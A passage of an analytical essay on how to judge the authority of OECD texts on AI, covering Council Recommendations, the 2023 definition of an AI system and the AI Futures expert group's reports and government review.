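| Declassified paper | The official body that approved its release | An approval line with the body's name and a date |
| Recommendation | The OECD Council and the governments that adhere to the text | "THE COUNCIL" at the start; a number beginning OECD/LEGAL |

Blog posts on the OECD.AI Policy Observatory can look like official explanations even when they express only their authors' opinions. The OECD's *What is AI?*, for example, explains the definition of an AI system in the AI Principles and quotes an OECD memorandum at length. It ends with a disclaimer that the opinions are "solely those of the authors" and not necessarily those of the OECD, GPAI or their member countries.

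Meeting summaries have no more authority. The expert group on AI futures meets under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so readers cannot weigh an opinion by its source. Several of the group's summaries are marked "Unclassified" at the foot of the page, which means that they are not restricted but does not show that delegates approved them.

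The notice at the front of a longer report is a better guide to its authority than the series title, because the OECD says its *OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers* include both policy papers and working papers. The notice in the scenarios paper by Hobbs and colleagues describes working papers as "preliminary results or research in progress". An approval line is stronger evidence of official backing, although governments can agree to release a paper without endorsing everything in it.

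A Recommendation is easy to recognise because its text opens with "THE COUNCIL" in capitals, cites the article of the OECD's founding convention under which the Council acts, and names the committee that proposed it. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), for example, has the code C/MIN(2024)16/FINAL and the line "Adopted by the Council at Ministerial level on 3 May 2024".

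Even here, the code alone may not be enough to judge a text's authority. The next number in the sequence, C/MIN(2024)17, belongs to the OECD (2024) report on how countries had carried out the Recommendation. That report, which covers the Principles' first five years, went to the Council for information and was marked "For Official Use". The published edition of the Recommendation also begins with several pages of background, but its disclaimer excludes such "additional material" from the members' official views.

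### What a Recommendation commits governments to

The OECD Council's Decisions bind all members except those that abstain. According to the OECD's description of its legal instruments, a Recommendation is instead a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry out.

The OECD has no sanctions for either kind of act. It relies on comparison and peer pressure, and the results vary greatly among members, according to Instituto Talanoa's *Enhancing Brazil´s environmental regulatory effectiveness* (2023). That brief covers environmental policy, so it is only indirect evidence on AI.

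Governments take adherence to the AI Principles seriously. Before the May 2024 revision, the European Commission asked the Council of the EU for approval to declare the EU's adherence (*EU's adherence to the OECD Draft Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). After the revision, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had endorsed the Principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*.

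There is less evidence of what adherents did next. The 2024 report to the Council concluded that they were implementing the Recommendation and that it was a useful reference for national policy. But the Digital Policy Committee, which had proposed the Recommendation, also prepared the report.

### Two cases that reached the Council

#### The 2018 expert group and the AI Principles

When CDEP agreed in May 2018 to form the expert group, it already planned to develop a draft Recommendation in 2019, so the experts were working towards a Council act. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the background pages of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

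CDEP, not the expert group, drafted the Recommendation. It used the group's final document, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. The Council adopted the Recommendation at ministerial level on 22 May. A month later, G20 leaders in Osaka welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it.

The OECD says the group's work "informed" the draft. The experts' influence is easiest to see in the Recommendation's definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle. The group's own paper presents a common understanding of an AI system and a framework for the stages of its lifecycle. Marko Grobelnik, who later co-chaired the expert group on incidents, co-moderated the group's "What is AI" subgroup, according to the OECD's list of participants.

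The Council made its decision only three months after the 2018 expert group's last meeting. But the committee had commissioned the group's work, the committee's chair also chaired the group, and dozens of its members represented governments. These advantages make its experience a poor guide to what an expert group can achieve with an idea of its own.

#### The 2023 definition of an AI system

The definition went back to the Council four years later. While preparing the five-year report through the Working Party, CDEP saw a chance to update the definition before the report was ready. It approved a draft in a joint session with the Working Party on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted the new wording on 8 November.

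The 2019 definition covered systems with human-defined objectives and listed their outputs as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The new definition covers "explicit or implicit" objectives, adds "content" to the outputs to make clear that generative AI is included, and allows for systems that keep changing after deployment.

An explanatory memorandum followed on 5 March 2024. It draws on expert input, but the OECD did not submit it to the Council and describes its contents as "proposed clarifications" on the memorandum's web page (OECD, 2024).

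This matters to anyone who uses the definition in a law or a contract. Under the definition, an AI system "infers" how to generate outputs. Engineers generally use "inference" for the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output, but according to the memorandum, the wording also refers to the building phase, when a model is derived from data. That may well be the best reading, but the Council adopted the wording without the explanation.

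The blog post *What is AI?* quotes the memorandum and adds its authors' own views, for example that the intelligence of a hand-built system comes partly from the engineer who supplies the knowledge. The same definition therefore appears in three documents, but only one of them has the Council's authority.

The Council revised the Recommendation again in May 2024. The changes covered misinformation, environmental sustainability and people's ability to override or shut down unsafe systems, among other things. The OECD's account of the 2023 and 2024 revisions credits the committee and the Working Party and does not mention an expert group. Experts may have contributed through either body, but only the original Principles are known to have started from an expert group's document.

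### The AI Futures group and its 2024 report

The expert group on AI futures had the task of looking at AI's possible long-term benefits and risks and suggesting what governments should do about them. Its task did not include preparing a Recommendation.

Governments influenced that task before the experts first met. On 13 July 2023 the OECD presented the new group, then 54 experts, with a proposed vision based on feedback from the Working Party. The plan ended with recommendations "for governments' review". According to the OECD's summary, the experts broadly supported the vision, but some wanted to settle the underlying values before recommending any policies. The group agreed that its publications should respect differing views and not force a consensus.

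In its first year the group used research, discussion and a survey of its members to identify 21 potential benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options. The report was to cover the ten most important of each, leaving 95 of the 125 items off the priority lists. According to the OECD's summary of a meeting on 25 June 2024, co-chair Francesca Rossi described the lists of ten while the experts were still commenting on the draft and before the Working Party had reviewed it, so the cut did not result from governments' review.

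The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) came out on 14 November, less than five months later. Delegates can have spent only part of that time reviewing it, because the Secretariat also had to deal with the experts' comments and prepare the report for publication.

The published priorities are not especially timid. They include clearer liability rules, AI "red lines" and investment in AI safety, and the risks include concentration of power. The group promised "policy recommendations" in its 2023 concept note, but the report's summary uses "policy priorities" instead. The staff had good reason to avoid the earlier term, since "Recommendation" has a special meaning at the OECD and the Council had not adopted the list, though the change could also be a sign of softening.

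The OECD's catalogue labels the report a "Policy paper" rather than a working paper, and the Secretariat planned to have the Working Party review the draft, but neither fact proves that a committee approved the text. Anyone who wants to cite the report as the position of OECD governments needs to check its approval line and disclaimer. The OECD describes it only as "informed by insights from the Expert Group", so it is not a joint statement by the experts either.

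#### Formal papers and faster ones

In June 2024 the co-chairs and the Secretariat proposed that in its second year the group produce formal OECD publications on topics where "the full buy-in of OECD members" added most value, and blog posts and working papers on exploratory or disputed topics, where speed mattered more. They also suggested examining the experts' disagreements directly, such as whether people could lose control of advanced AI.

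The scenarios paper by Hobbs and colleagues took the less formal route and has no approval line. The group started work on it in March 2025, and it appeared in February 2026, about four months after its October 2025 cut-off for information. That interval is not directly comparable with the one for the 2024 report, but it gives little support to the idea that avoiding formal approval makes publication much faster.

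According to the OECD (2025) summary of the March meeting, the group was to assess how likely each scenario was and what it would mean for policy. The published paper, however, assigns no probabilities and has no chapter on policy implications. Nine government delegations had commented on it, so a suspicious reader might see their influence in both omissions.

At the March meeting, some experts argued that capabilities alone were a weak basis for policy advice, because so much depends on how people deploy and govern AI. They discussed starting with technical scenarios and adding the wider context later. The experts consulted for the paper also had little confidence that they could predict progress to 2030.

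Something similar happened to a proposal on red lines. In November 2024 Yuko Harayama, head of GPAI's expert support centre in Tokyo, presented three possible projects for 2025: agentic AI, red lines in high-risk industries, and ways to make AI safe by design. GPAI's members were also reviewing these proposals. In March the group began work on agentic AI and capability scenarios, but not on the other two proposals. The OECD (2025) summary of the November meeting records broad agreement among participants that the group should concentrate on what it did best, including scenarios, though governments may have preferred this outcome too.

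At that same meeting, 16 months after the group first discussed this, participants were still asking for a process that would let publications reflect disagreement. One expert suggested publishing the spread of opinions instead of seeking consensus. The OECD was already trying methods that could do this by producing numbers, in which disagreement is harder to hide than in a paragraph everyone has to accept. It had surveyed 166 members of ONE AI on risk thresholds for advanced AI and had planned a forecasting exercise to compare experts' estimates with those of people with good forecasting records.

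### Does government review help or harm?

The main argument for review is that it helps expert work become policy. Without CDEP and the Council, the 2018 group's paper would have had no adherents and no five-year report on its implementation. Commenting on drafts also makes officials aware of long AI reports they might otherwise miss.

But expert work can reach governments without formal approval. The AI Futures group's scenarios were a key input to an informal discussion of AI governance held by the OECD's Global Strategy Group on 15 and 16 October 2024, a month before the AI Futures group's report came out. Canada and Greece chaired the meeting, and GPAI members and countries applying to join the OECD took part. The OECD (2024) credits the meeting with helping to shape its strategic direction on AI, but does not identify a decision that changed as a result.

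Review by governments may also offset the influence of companies, because delegates, though they have interests too, answer to someone other than the companies. Staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta took part in the AI Futures group's first meeting. In June 2024, one participant complained that big technology companies often drive discussion of human-level AI to attract funding. In March 2025, as the group was starting to define agentic AI, a policy executive from Anthropic demonstrated the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model to it. The OECD's terms of reference require experts to avoid conflicts of interest, but give an expert who has one "the option" to withdraw from a discussion or send a replacement.

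The objections to government review are that it causes delay and may weaken the experts' independence. Governments nominate many of the experts, comment on a group's task, may attend its discussions and then review its draft. Experts may therefore leave out a finding they expect governments to reject, and comparing drafts would not reveal the omission.

This is less worrying than it sounds, because the AI Futures group is not docile. Its first meeting included officials and company staff, but also people from the Future of Life Institute, Access Now and the AI Now Institute, which often criticise governments and technology companies. Members disagreed openly when they discussed open-source models and human-level AI.

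Research does little to settle the question. Salzman notes in *The Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development's Role in International Law* that few people, even among international lawyers, know what the OECD really does, and that political scientists and legal scholars have paid it little attention. The published records of the AI Futures group show no case of delegates weakening a finding, but they probably would not show one if it had happened.

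The best test would be to compare the 2024 report with the draft the Secretariat was preparing for the Working Party. If the OECD circulated that draft in the second half of 2024 with the usual marking, the three-year restriction should end in the second half of 2027.
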